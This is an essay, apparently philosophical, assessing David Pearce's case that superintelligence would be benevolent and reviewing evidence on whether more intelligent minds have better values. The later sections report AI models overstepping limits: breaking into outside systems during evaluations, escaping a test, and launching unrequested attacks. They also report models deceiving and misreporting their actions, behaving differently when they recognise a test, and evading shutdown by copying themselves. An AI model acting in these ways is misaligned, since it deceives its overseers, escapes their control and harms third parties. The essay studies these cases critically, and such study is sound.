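It is hard to deny that agony is bad for the person who feels it, and Pearce doubts that "I'm in agony, but it doesn't matter" even makes sense. He admits on HedWeb that he can't adequately explain one possible exception, the very small number of Buddhist monks who have burned themselves to death with apparent indifference. Perhaps they felt the sensation without the awfulness that makes it agony. An egoist can agree that your agony is bad for you and still take no interest in it. Pearce replies that, according to science, none of us has a special place in the universe,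 so if suffering is bad for me, it is bad for anyone. The egoist can agree with that too and still not care, so Pearce needs him to feel your pain in order to move him.

People with mirror-touch synaesthesia may feel a stab of pain when they see someone get cut. Pearce imagines a superintelligence with a much more powerful form of this ability, covering every creature it can reach. This would be very demanding by his own account, because he thinks understanding a bat's experience takes neurons like a bat's. The knowledge might also be unbearable. In 2026 Pearce wrote that anyone who really understood suicidal despair or cluster headaches would go insane, and that even he doesn't really understand what he is writing about. A mind that shared the agony of every suffering animal on Earth would be in a far worse state, and people in agony don't plan well. It could protect itself by keeping its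 knowledge more detached, but sociopaths have that kind of knowledge, and it leaves them unmoved by others' suffering.

Pearce's plans for our descendants make this harder. He wants to make unpleasant experience physically impossible for them, yet he also thinks that people can doubt the importance of suffering only while they aren't feeling any. If his plan succeeds and he is right about suffering, our descendants would struggle to understand agony. This would matter until all suffering had ended, because they are supposed to help end it.

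Pearce's argument also requires that anyone who understands pain be motivated to relieve it. He says that an expert who knows every fact about pain but feels no urge to relieve it knows only its formal properties, such as which neurons fire. Similarly, he says sociopaths know that their victims suffer but can't adequately represent what the suffering is like. He regards this as an intellectual failure that most of us share to some degree.

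Suppose the expert has had kidney stones, remembers them vividly, and would still rather play golf than treat a patient who has them. Pearce could say that a memory of pain isn't adequate knowledge of it either. But if he counts knowledge as adequate only when it moves someone, then adequate knowledge moves people by definition, and no example could refute him. We would still not know whether a very intelligent mind must have such knowledge.

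A sadist is an even harder case, because he enjoys hurting people only if he knows it hurts. Pearce replies that you can't go around hurting others if you feel their pain as your own. That would surely put off many sadists, but people accept pain for the sake of something they enjoy more, as they do when they eat very hot chillies. If a sadist feels 5 units of his victim's pain and gets 20 units of pleasure from causing it, he is still 15 units ahead. Pearce thinks a full-spectrum superintelligence would be too rational to behave like this, but then its good will has to come from its rationality rather than from shared pain.

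A kind person can't work out what to do from shared pain alone. If seeing you hurt makes me hurt, I can help you, but I can also look away or find a way to switch off my synaesthesia. I could even end the pain for both of us by killing you painlessly.

If a superintelligence did feel everyone's experiences as its own and couldn't turn them off, it would probably be impartial, because it would have no reason to care about one pain more than another equally bad pain. But impartiality is not especially good for humans. Pearce says a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who can't yet talk, and he compares the phrase "human-friendly" superintelligence to "Aryan-friendly" superintelligence. He finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to keep existing in our current form.

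Even if the argument works, it applies only to minds that feel. Pearce thinks that digital computers never will.

### Phenomenal binding

When you watch a red ball roll across a table, some of your neurons respond to its colour, others to its edges and others to its motion, yet you experience a single rolling ball. Phenomenal binding is the joining of separate bits of experience like these into one conscious experience. Brain damage can partly disrupt it. People with simultanagnosia can't perceive more than one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia have trouble seeing motion.

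Binding is especially important to Pearce because he thinks we never see the outside world directly. He told Vinding (2021), in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, that consciousness includes the entire world a person seems to see, as well as thoughts and emotions. He thinks the brain builds this world as a kind of simulation and can do so only through binding.

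He argues that the brain couldn't do this if neurons were simply separate cells exchanging signals, because "a pack of neurons isn't a mind" (Pearce, 2015). If all 1.3 billion people in China held hands, nobody would expect them to become a single conscious subject, and he sees no reason why about 80 billion neurons should. The problem remains even if every neuron is slightly conscious. Pearce suspects that experience is the basic stuff of the physical world, but he thinks a collection of tiny experiences would be mere "mind-dust", a phrase he associates with the psychologist William James.

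One popular suggestion is that the brain binds features when the neurons responsible for them fire together. Pearce answers that this only restates the problem, because many things happen at the same time without forming a mind. He is right that timing alone explains little. But his comparison with China is weaker than it looks, because it relies on our feeling that a crowd of separate things couldn't be conscious. Anyone who looked at a brain under a microscope without knowing what it was might feel the same way about the brain.

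Pearce looks for the answer in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that would normally exclude one another, as when a particle takes two paths at once. As long as the combination stays coherent, meaning its parts can still interfere with each other, it is one state rather than several. Pearce proposes that the neurons responding to the ball's colour, edges and motion briefly enter such a state, and that your experience of the ball is what it feels like to be in that state.

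Engineers design digital computers so that quantum effects don't disturb their calculations. Pearce concludes from this that no program running on a digital computer can bind anything. The slides in HedWeb's *Full Spectrum Superintelligence* call a computer's ignorance of sentience "architecturally hardwired". The young Yudkowsky held a similar view, but Pearce, unlike him, relies on the standard equations of physics. Pearce leaves open what quantum computers might do in the distant future, so he doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious.

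The trouble is that coherence disappears very quickly in a warm, wet brain. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 how quickly. Pearce gives Tegmark's figure as 10⁻¹³ seconds in his 2012 essay, while Pearce gives 10⁻¹⁵ seconds in the 2020 one, which is a hundred times shorter. Even the longer time looks hopeless. A neuron that fires 200 times a second, which is close to the maximum, sends a signal every five milliseconds, and

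5 × 10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹³ = 5 × 10¹⁰,

so the coherence would vanish in one fifty-billionth of the time between two signals. Most critics conclude that it couldn't possibly play any part in thinking.

Pearce accepts the estimate but rejects the conclusion. He suggests that experience consists of about 10¹³ coherent "frames" a second, much as a film that looks continuous consists of about 30 still pictures a second. Signals from the eyes are much slower, and in his view they select which frames the brain produces. When you dream, the brain produces frames largely without their guidance.

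A film looks continuous because its viewer's brain is too slow to separate the pictures, but nobody is watching Pearce's frames. He therefore has to explain how trillions of them make up one second of seeing a ball roll, which is the binding problem again, across moments instead of neurons. He could say that each frame is a complete experience and that we are unified only for an instant, but it is hard to see how anything could seem to roll in 10⁻¹³ seconds.

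He also has to show that the brain's superpositions do something useful. Computer chips may contain fleeting superpositions too, and he dismisses those as noise. He thinks evolution made use of those in the brain, but he concedes that without an experiment his proposal is "little more than philosophical hand-waving".

Pearce's proposed experiment uses interferometry, which reveals a superposition through the pattern its parts make when they interfere. An ordinary mixture of states wouldn't produce that pattern. Physicists have no interferometer sensitive enough to study a working brain on these timescales. Pearce predicts that such an instrument would find coherent states whose structure matches what the person is experiencing, such as the ball, while most researchers would expect to find only noise. *An Organic Singularity* lists this among four "controversial predictions", alongside the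 claims that digital computers will never be conscious in any significant way, that software minds are impossible and that nobody will ever upload a human mind. Pearce tried to design a version of the experiment using mini-brains, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, but found the technical problems too daunting.

If the experiment found only noise, Pearce would lose his main reason for thinking that digital minds are impossible. Finding the matching states would be an astonishing discovery about the brain, but it wouldn't show that nothing else can bind. Pearce uses the word "zombies" for machines that may act intelligently but feel nothing, yet in 2025 he wrote on HedWeb that he may be "catastrophically wrong", and that people who don't believe in digital suffering need to make sure they aren't making a terrible moral mistake.

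### A machine that feels nothing

Even if Pearce is right that no digital computer will ever feel anything, one could still kill us, because an optimisation process, in Yudkowsky's sense, doesn't need a mind. Pearce's theory makes this more worrying, because he expects a superintelligence to be kind only if it feels others' pain, and a machine that can't feel would have no such reason to spare us.

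One of Pearce's replies is that consciousness must have effects, because it causes us to talk about it. On HedWeb he challenges people who predict that AI will cause human extinction to defend epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects. But their prediction doesn't require that view, because human planning could depend on consciousness even if an AI's planning would not, just as birds need feathers to fly and aeroplanes don't.

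He also argues that a machine without feelings would be bad at predicting people, because calculating the movement of every particle in a human brain would take it longer than the age of the universe. This calculation would indeed take that long, but nobody predicts people that way. Pearce allows that a machine can learn from regularities in behaviour, such as Fred's daily walk to the bus stop. With enough examples, it could also learn what frightens Fred and which lies he tends to believe.

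Finally, Pearce says that an ordinary person who dislikes a dangerous AI could switch it off at the mains. To prevent this, he argues, the AI would need to watch the whole world and persuade people in real time to protect its power supply. This is a poor answer to software that has copied itself to thousands of computers, or that behaves well until switching it off would no longer help, though it may be a good answer to a machine that sits in one building and reveals its intentions.

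In 2012 Pearce was more cautious than these replies suggest. He thought it safest to be agnostic about whether machines would ever match our ability to model the world and other minds, and wrote that we underestimate the risk of "zombie infestation at our peril". He described a zombie that converts the world's matter into pure bliss or pure misery, depending on its programming, with no idea of the significance of its actions.

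A paperclip maximiser would be a machine of the same kind, but Pearce tends to treat the idea as a philosophical mistake. In the 2020 essay he says this "bizarre-sounding possibility" follows from the antirealist ethics of Yudkowsky's institute, which holds that no ultimate goal is true or false. If agony really is bad, a mind that cares only about paperclips has failed to understand something important. But Bostrom argued that a machine could fail to understand this and still plan very well. Pearce should find that easier to accept than most moral realists do, since he thinks digital machines can never understand that agony is bad.

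He also points out that some people might welcome the paperclips. The philosopher David Benatar argues that it is better never to have been born, and on a view like his, a universe of only paperclips would be good for sentient beings because none would exist to suffer.

### Blindsided

Language models have made it much harder to believe that a machine must feel to deal with people. Pearce is fairly sure that they are zombies, but in 2025 he wrote that on most subjects he would trust ChatGPT or Grok over more than 99.99 per cent of humans. He also commented on a report that young people in China were using the chatbot DeepSeek for therapy, including one who said it had moved them to tears. He remarked that zombie AI can behave more kindly than humans and is potentially more diabolical.

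In 2026 Pearce admitted that he had been "completely blindsided" by the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He said he was now very cautious about setting any limit on what a zombie can do. In chess, he said, binding lets most people outplay someone with simultanagnosia, who struggles to see the whole board, but the chess program Stockfish beats everyone despite experiencing nothing. He remained confident only that AI on classical computers will never have minds.

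That is a large concession. If an unfeeling machine can surpass us at chess despite the advantage binding gives us, it may also surpass us at engineering, persuasion and war. Pearce can still say that such a machine would know nothing about what experience is like, but that ignorance was supposed to stop it from defeating us. He hasn't drawn that conclusion, and in the same posts he calls most AI risks "moonshine", although he adds that a few are so nasty that nobody should put them in print.

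Pearce has become more hopeful about AI and now thinks it might help end suffering within this century, for example by designing combinations of genes that keep people happy, though he fears politics will get in the way. But AI capable of redesigning life on Earth within decades would almost certainly arrive before any full-spectrum superintelligence. In the years between, our safety would depend on the goals of machines that, in his view, can't care about us. Kurzweil's merger of humans and AI has the same timing problem.

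Pearce does have a suggestion for those years. In 2025 he wrote that with a sound theory of consciousness, engineers could build unfeeling AI that reliably detects sentient beings and treats them well. This amounts to a new version of Friendly AI, and it would need both that theory and a way to give the machine the right goal.

### Would it keep life going?

A mind that cared about suffering above all else might decide that ending life was the surest way to end suffering. Pearce wrote in 2012 that idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than misanthropes are. He had in mind compassionate negative utilitarians with expertise in biological weapons or AI. Negative utilitarians think that reducing suffering matters most, and Pearce is one himself.

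This conclusion is hard to avoid. Suppose, for example, that a superintelligence can end all life painlessly, reform life gradually as Pearce proposes, or convert all matter into "utilitronium", a hypothetical substance arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

| Choice | Future suffering | Future happiness |
|---|---|---|
| End all life painlessly | 0 | 0 |
| Reform life gradually | 100 | 10,000 |
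| Convert everything into utilitronium | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Gradual reform, the future Pearce prefers, doesn't come first whether we count only suffering or happiness as well. If only suffering counts, ending life is best, because reform leaves some creatures to suffer while they wait. When happiness is included, reform beats extinction by 9,900, but utilitronium beats both by an enormous margin.

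Pearce replies that a superintelligence might have a duty to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, which it couldn't do if it had destroyed itself along with everyone else. In 2025 he gave a talk about AI "rescue missions" to planets where animals suffer, although he thinks Earth may be the only place with life. He also argues that once suffering is gone, a negative utilitarian has no further reason to end anyone's life. He says nobody knows what utilitronium would be like, or how a superintelligence should weigh a few very intense minds against a vast number of tiny pleasures. He recommends gradual reform partly because people with very different ethical beliefs could accept it.

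That is a good reason for humans to agree on his plan, but a superintelligence that acts only on pleasure and pain doesn't need a compromise. Pearce doesn't promise that humanity would survive such a mind. He wrote in 2025 that no full-spectrum superintelligence would choose to conserve "pain-ridden Darwinian malware", his phrase for life as evolution made it. A year later he wrote that classical utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, is inconsistent with long-term human survival. He also called it the most credible candidate if value turns out to be a natural fact.

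Pearce doesn't regard this as a tragedy. Small children cease to exist when they grow into adults, he says, and humans may disappear in a similar way by growing into something better. This is more comforting than Moravec's comparison of humanity to a parent who dies, if the change is gradual and people choose it. Pearce also thinks a superintelligence might turn people into blissful angels, and his comparison would be much less comforting if it did so without asking them.

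Pearce thinks a compassionate superintelligence would probably keep sentience going in a happier form, but he isn't sure. In 2026 he was still asking how likely it is that an AI told to end suffering would end sentient life instead of reprogramming it. He said he talks about bliss partly to make clear that he wants "paradise - rather than oblivion", but his preference doesn't show what such an AI would do.

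His own account of empathy suggests a stronger defence. A mind that fully understood people would know that most of them, including many who are in pain, want to go on living as themselves. If it respected that wish, it would have reason to cure them and not to kill them or turn them into something else. But Pearce calls pleasure and pain "the world's inbuilt metric of significance", and by that measure a painless death that nobody sees coming would barely matter. To use this defence, he would have to accept that what people want can matter even when it makes no difference to how anyone feels.

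## Evidence on whether more intelligent minds have better values

Pearce's argument depends on a link between intelligence and goodness, because he expects a mind that fully understood suffering to want to end it. Hall's argument also depends on this link, and Goertzel's does to some extent. Kurzweil relies more on the machines' origins than on their intelligence, and Moravec could give up the link and still welcome the robots. Nobody can test the link on a superintelligence yet, but studies of animals, people and language models offer relevant evidence.

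### Which animals help

Goertzel claims that more intelligent animals tend to be more compassionate. Biologists have mostly tested a narrower trait, prosociality, which means helping another animal while giving up little or nothing. *Prosocial and antisocial choices in a monogamous cichlid with biparental care* describes the standard experiment, in which an animal chooses between an option that feeds only itself and one that also feeds a companion. The animal loses nothing by feeding its companion, so if it cared even slightly about the companion, it should choose the second option more often.

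Chimpanzees don't do this consistently. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality
* reports the same of bonobos, in this experiment and in one where an animal can deliver food to its group but not to itself. Ravens are among the cleverest birds, yet *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* found that young ones rarely gave anything away when they had nothing to gain. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists rats, wolves and African grey parrots among the animals that have shown some tendency to help. Grey parrots are very clever and rats are much less clever than chimpanzees, so intelligence doesn't reliably predict which animals will help.

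Shared childcare is a better guide than intelligence to how much a primate species helps others. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, reports that primates help more in species where animals other than the mother look after the infants. Helping is highest in humans and in marmosets and their relatives, although a marmoset's brain weighs about eight grams, roughly a fiftieth of a chimpanzee's. A marmoset with food will often call the young over and wait for them to take it, and *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* notes that captive groups may share up to 80 per cent of the food items they obtain in tests.

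This pattern has exceptions too. Cotton-top tamarins and meerkats share childcare, but the corvid study lists both among the animals that didn't help. Burkart also found differences within one species, in data from 49 common marmosets. Groups with more female helpers were less generous and less tolerant, and male helpers, but not female ones, were more generous if they were older or had experience of rearing infants. She links this to the different reproductive strategies of males and females. Lower intelligence in groups with more females is not a plausible explanation.

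An animal that ignores its companion in these experiments may not have understood the apparatus, and giving away free food is a small part of compassion. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* adds that studying only primates leaves some explanations untested. For example, primates seldom hunt together, so we can't learn much from them about whether cooperative hunting makes animals kinder. Humans look like the best case for Goertzel because we are the cleverest animals and among the most helpful, but we also share childcare, and we can't tell from one species whether intelligence or shared childcare made us helpful.

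### Clever people

The evidence from humans supports his view better. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* reviews several studies in which people who scored higher on cognitive tests trusted others more and gave more in economic games. Verbal ability predicted how much people donated to charity even after researchers controlled for income, wealth, education, health and personality.

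The review also cites a meta-analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments with students at American colleges. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more for each additional 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT, the university admissions test. The colleges differ in many ways besides test scores, so this comparison doesn't show that intelligence made anyone more cooperative.

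Even if it did, the reason might have little to do with kindness. Suppose two players get 3 points each when both cooperate and 1 each when both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and never forgives, cooperating for ten rounds earns 30 points, while betraying throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. A clever selfish player will therefore cooperate. But in a game of one round, betrayal earns 5 and cooperation earns 3, so the same player will betray. Hall expects intelligent creatures to see that dishonesty works against them in the long run, and the college results fit his account. But on that account, a superintelligence has a reason to be decent only towards those who can later help or harm it.

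The donations are better evidence of real generosity, since a charity can't retaliate. But according to the paper's results, mindfulness may go with less helping among highly intelligent people, so the link between intelligence and helping seems to depend on other features of a person's mind.

Human intelligence developed in a social animal that depended on others for food, protection and help with children. This left us with feelings that a machine need not share. When clever people turn out kinder, their intelligence may be helping them act on those feelings, or a good upbringing may have both raised their test scores and made them kinder. In either case, we can't infer from them what intelligence does in a mind without such feelings. Language models are a partial exception, because they learn from the writing of people who have these feelings.

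### Do cleverer models have better values?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied the values of language models directly, testing whether a model only repeats opinions or has a consistent set of preferences. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then checked whether a single scale of utility could explain the choices. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scale can explain its choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. They also checked whether the models treated gambles sensibly. A model that scores one outcome at 10 and another at 2 should score an even chance of each at 6.

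More capable models were more consistent. This is some evidence against Roko's 2008 suspicion that powerful minds might be too untidy to count as optimisers. Yudkowsky's picture of an engine with a scoring function would also lead us to expect this result, although the models may still be far from perfectly consistent.

However, consistent preferences aren't necessarily good ones. The researchers estimated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI presumably didn't intend either preference. Consistency can also make bad values more harmful, since a miser who never wavers is more likely to leave his relatives with nothing than someone torn between greed and generosity.

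The study measured answers to a questionnaire, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Someone forced to choose between two groups of strangers might give an answer they would never act on, or change it if the wording changed slightly, and the same may be true of a language model. So the finding about particular lives is weaker than the finding about consistency, which rests on the overall pattern in many models. But that pattern gives the hopeful little support, because if intelligence mainly makes a mind's values more consistent, it will make the mind more reliably good or more reliably bad, depending on the values it already has.

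### A little bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 how easily a model's values can change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, summarises the experiment. The researchers took models that developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and never warns the user about them.

The models learned to write insecure code but also started giving toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese model. On a selected set of questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave such answers about a fifth of the time, while the original never did.

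In the comparison groups, models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did models trained on equally insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, where the assistant wasn't betraying anyone. The models trained on insecure code without such a request seem to have learned something more general from the examples, roughly that they were the kind of assistant that harms its users.

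This result may support Goertzel's plan to start an AGI off in education and healthcare. If betraying users in one kind of task makes a model worse in general, doing that work might make it better in general. The experiment directly shows only that bad habits spread, but OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the damage.

But the ease of changing a model in either direction is what the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. A few thousand examples, a tiny amount compared with the model's original training, turned a helpful assistant into a frequently malicious one. Neither its general intelligence nor the enormous amount of moral philosophy it must have been trained on prevented this. It is alarming that so little further training could undo the assistant's good behaviour.

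*Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the change as erosion of the model's earlier safety training. On this reading, the insecure code weakened whatever had kept the model well behaved more than it taught the model an evil philosophy. That is slightly reassuring about the model, but it makes the safety training look more fragile, because wearing something away is usually easier than building it.

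Developers also deliberately produce models with the same abilities but different conduct. When Anthropic tests what a model could do for a criminal, it uses a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to avoid harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two simulated political influence campaigns, one meant to discourage voting and another meant to inflame divisions between groups. The helpful-only version scored 23.5 and 26 out of 32, while the version that Anthropic sells refused both tasks. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.8, a less capable model, did somewhat worse, scoring 21 and 24. Greater intelligence improved performance on these tasks, but the model refused them only when it had the additional training.

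### Anthropic's improving scores

The best recent evidence for a link between intelligence and better values comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Anthropic mainly tests their conduct with an automated behavioural audit, which hugobowne describes in *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the model Mythos Preview. One AI invents users and computer systems for the model to deal with and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Another AI scores the result on about 30 qualities, such as honesty. Anthropic ran 2,300 of these sessions on Mythos Preview, using about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

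Alignment scores have mostly improved along with capability. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor, though some kinds of misbehaviour increased. hugobowne's *Section 4a* reports that Anthropic later described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "by a significant margin". Anthropic then found that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 but did worse than the company's more capable recent models. In July, Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 followed in September. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) reports that it did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in about 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that it is much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep the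 limits it has been given.

This record would be surprising if greater intelligence made models worse, but it doesn't show that intelligence made them better. Aeroplanes became both faster and safer over the same decades, but not because speed made them safer. Anthropic trains each model to follow a written constitution, and its growing experience with that training may explain the improvement. More capable models also don't always score better. Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 was well ahead at exploiting software vulnerabilities.

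The audit also doesn't cover everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that in tests of coding and computer use without its usual safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It was also the most willing to help with harmless security work, so it may have been more willing to help in general. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 5 itself, and an outside evaluation of Opus 5.5 by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, did not try to assess its alignment.

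A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released, although it was the best aligned. If a new model misbehaves a third as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is more than three times as high. A less aligned system can also be safer. When safety filters stop Opus 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which makes the combined system slightly less aligned on some measures, but Anthropic considers it safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

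Events outside the planned tests also made Anthropic less confident. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" in July to "low" by September, and it attributed the change to uncertainty after the incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* points out that even the July rating came with the qualification that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

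### OpenAI's worse-behaved successor

OpenAI's latest results point the other way. On 28 September 2026, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

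The same model was better at finishing complicated tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* suggests how the two might be connected. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", where an AI stops before finishing its work. An agent that pushes through obstacles will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are there for a reason, such as a rule against using somebody else's account. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said getting the balance right is difficult.

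The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had already shown a similar problem. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed unrequested attacks on software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none, though the institute gave it a smaller set of tests. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Real systems have also been harmed, most seriously in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

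These results show that more capable models don't always behave better. They don't show the reverse either, since Anthropic's models improved during the same months. What a company trains its models to do seems to matter more than how intelligent they are. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to Goertzel and Kurzweil, who expect people to find faults by testing and correct them. OpenAI found this fault before the public had the model, but it had already released GPT-6 Astra and does not yet know what made the newer model worse.

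### Knowing, saying and doing

A mind can know what is right without saying so, or say what is right without doing it. Bostrom made much the same point to Yudkowsky in 1998, and there are now examples in language models.

Leading AI models know a great deal about what people consider right, and any of them can explain why it is wrong to deceive a customer. But when Anthropic used AI to review more than a million records of Opus 5's training, it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its private reasoning. Opus 5 also sometimes gives in to users who push it to accept something it knows is false, though less often than most other recent Claude models.

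GPT-6 Astra provided a clearer case of a model recognising a limit without obeying it. The British testers found that it sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted limits and then did it anyway, for reasons such as the action being harmless or nobody having explicitly forbidden it.

A motivational internalist would deny that the model really grasped that the action was wrong. But then we could find out whether the model has this deeper understanding only by watching what it does, not from its explanations of right and wrong, however sophisticated.

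Watching what a model does isn't enough either, because a bad action doesn't always reveal bad values. In Anthropic's four incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but by mistake it had access to the real internet. If Claude believed them, it didn't know that its actions could affect real systems. Good behaviour is ambiguous too, since a model might follow the rules because it cares about people or because training rewarded it for following them.

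Most of these tests also measure whether a model stays within limits set by its developers and users, which is different from being good. In 1998, Yudkowsky wanted a machine that would overrule its programmers if they were wrong about morality. Such a machine might score very badly on Anthropic's audit, even if it was right.

### What the tests can't reach

Models may behave well because they recognise a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't say so. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. Opus 5's outputs mentioned possible testing less often than those of other recent models, but Anthropic doesn't know why. When its researchers examined the model's internal workings,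 they still found cases in which it had detected that it was being graded but didn't mention it.

Even a perfect score from a model that suspected nothing would leave room for rare failures. Imagine a model that behaves badly in 0.15 per cent of situations. Its chance of getting through 2,000 independent tests without a single failure is

0.9985²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. So a clean record in an audit of that size can rule out failure rates much above 0.15 per cent with reasonable confidence, but no lower. In a million real conversations, that rate would still produce about 1,500 failures. For most products this would be tolerable, because each failure does limited harm. For a superintelligence that could seize power, one might be enough.

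More tests would lower the number but would not remove the main difficulty, which is that nobody can give an AI a real opportunity to overpower humanity and see whether the AI takes it. Testers can only simulate one, and a superintelligence would be better than any present model at noticing the simulation. Models too weak to overpower anyone can pass the test without ever having had a real opportunity to take power.

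Researchers could instead project the trend in current models forward, but that trend might not continue. Water heated from 20 to 99 degrees stays liquid, and someone who had seen only that might not expect steam. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. It also warns that models may be hiding forms of misbehaviour that appear only in particular circumstances. Anthropic has more access to these models than anyone else, so outsiders should not be more certain than the company is.

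Present tests don't prove the pessimists' case either. Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and Anthropic judged that it was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. That is very different from plotting against humanity, but a far more powerful machine could still harm people who were in the way of a task it was trying to finish.
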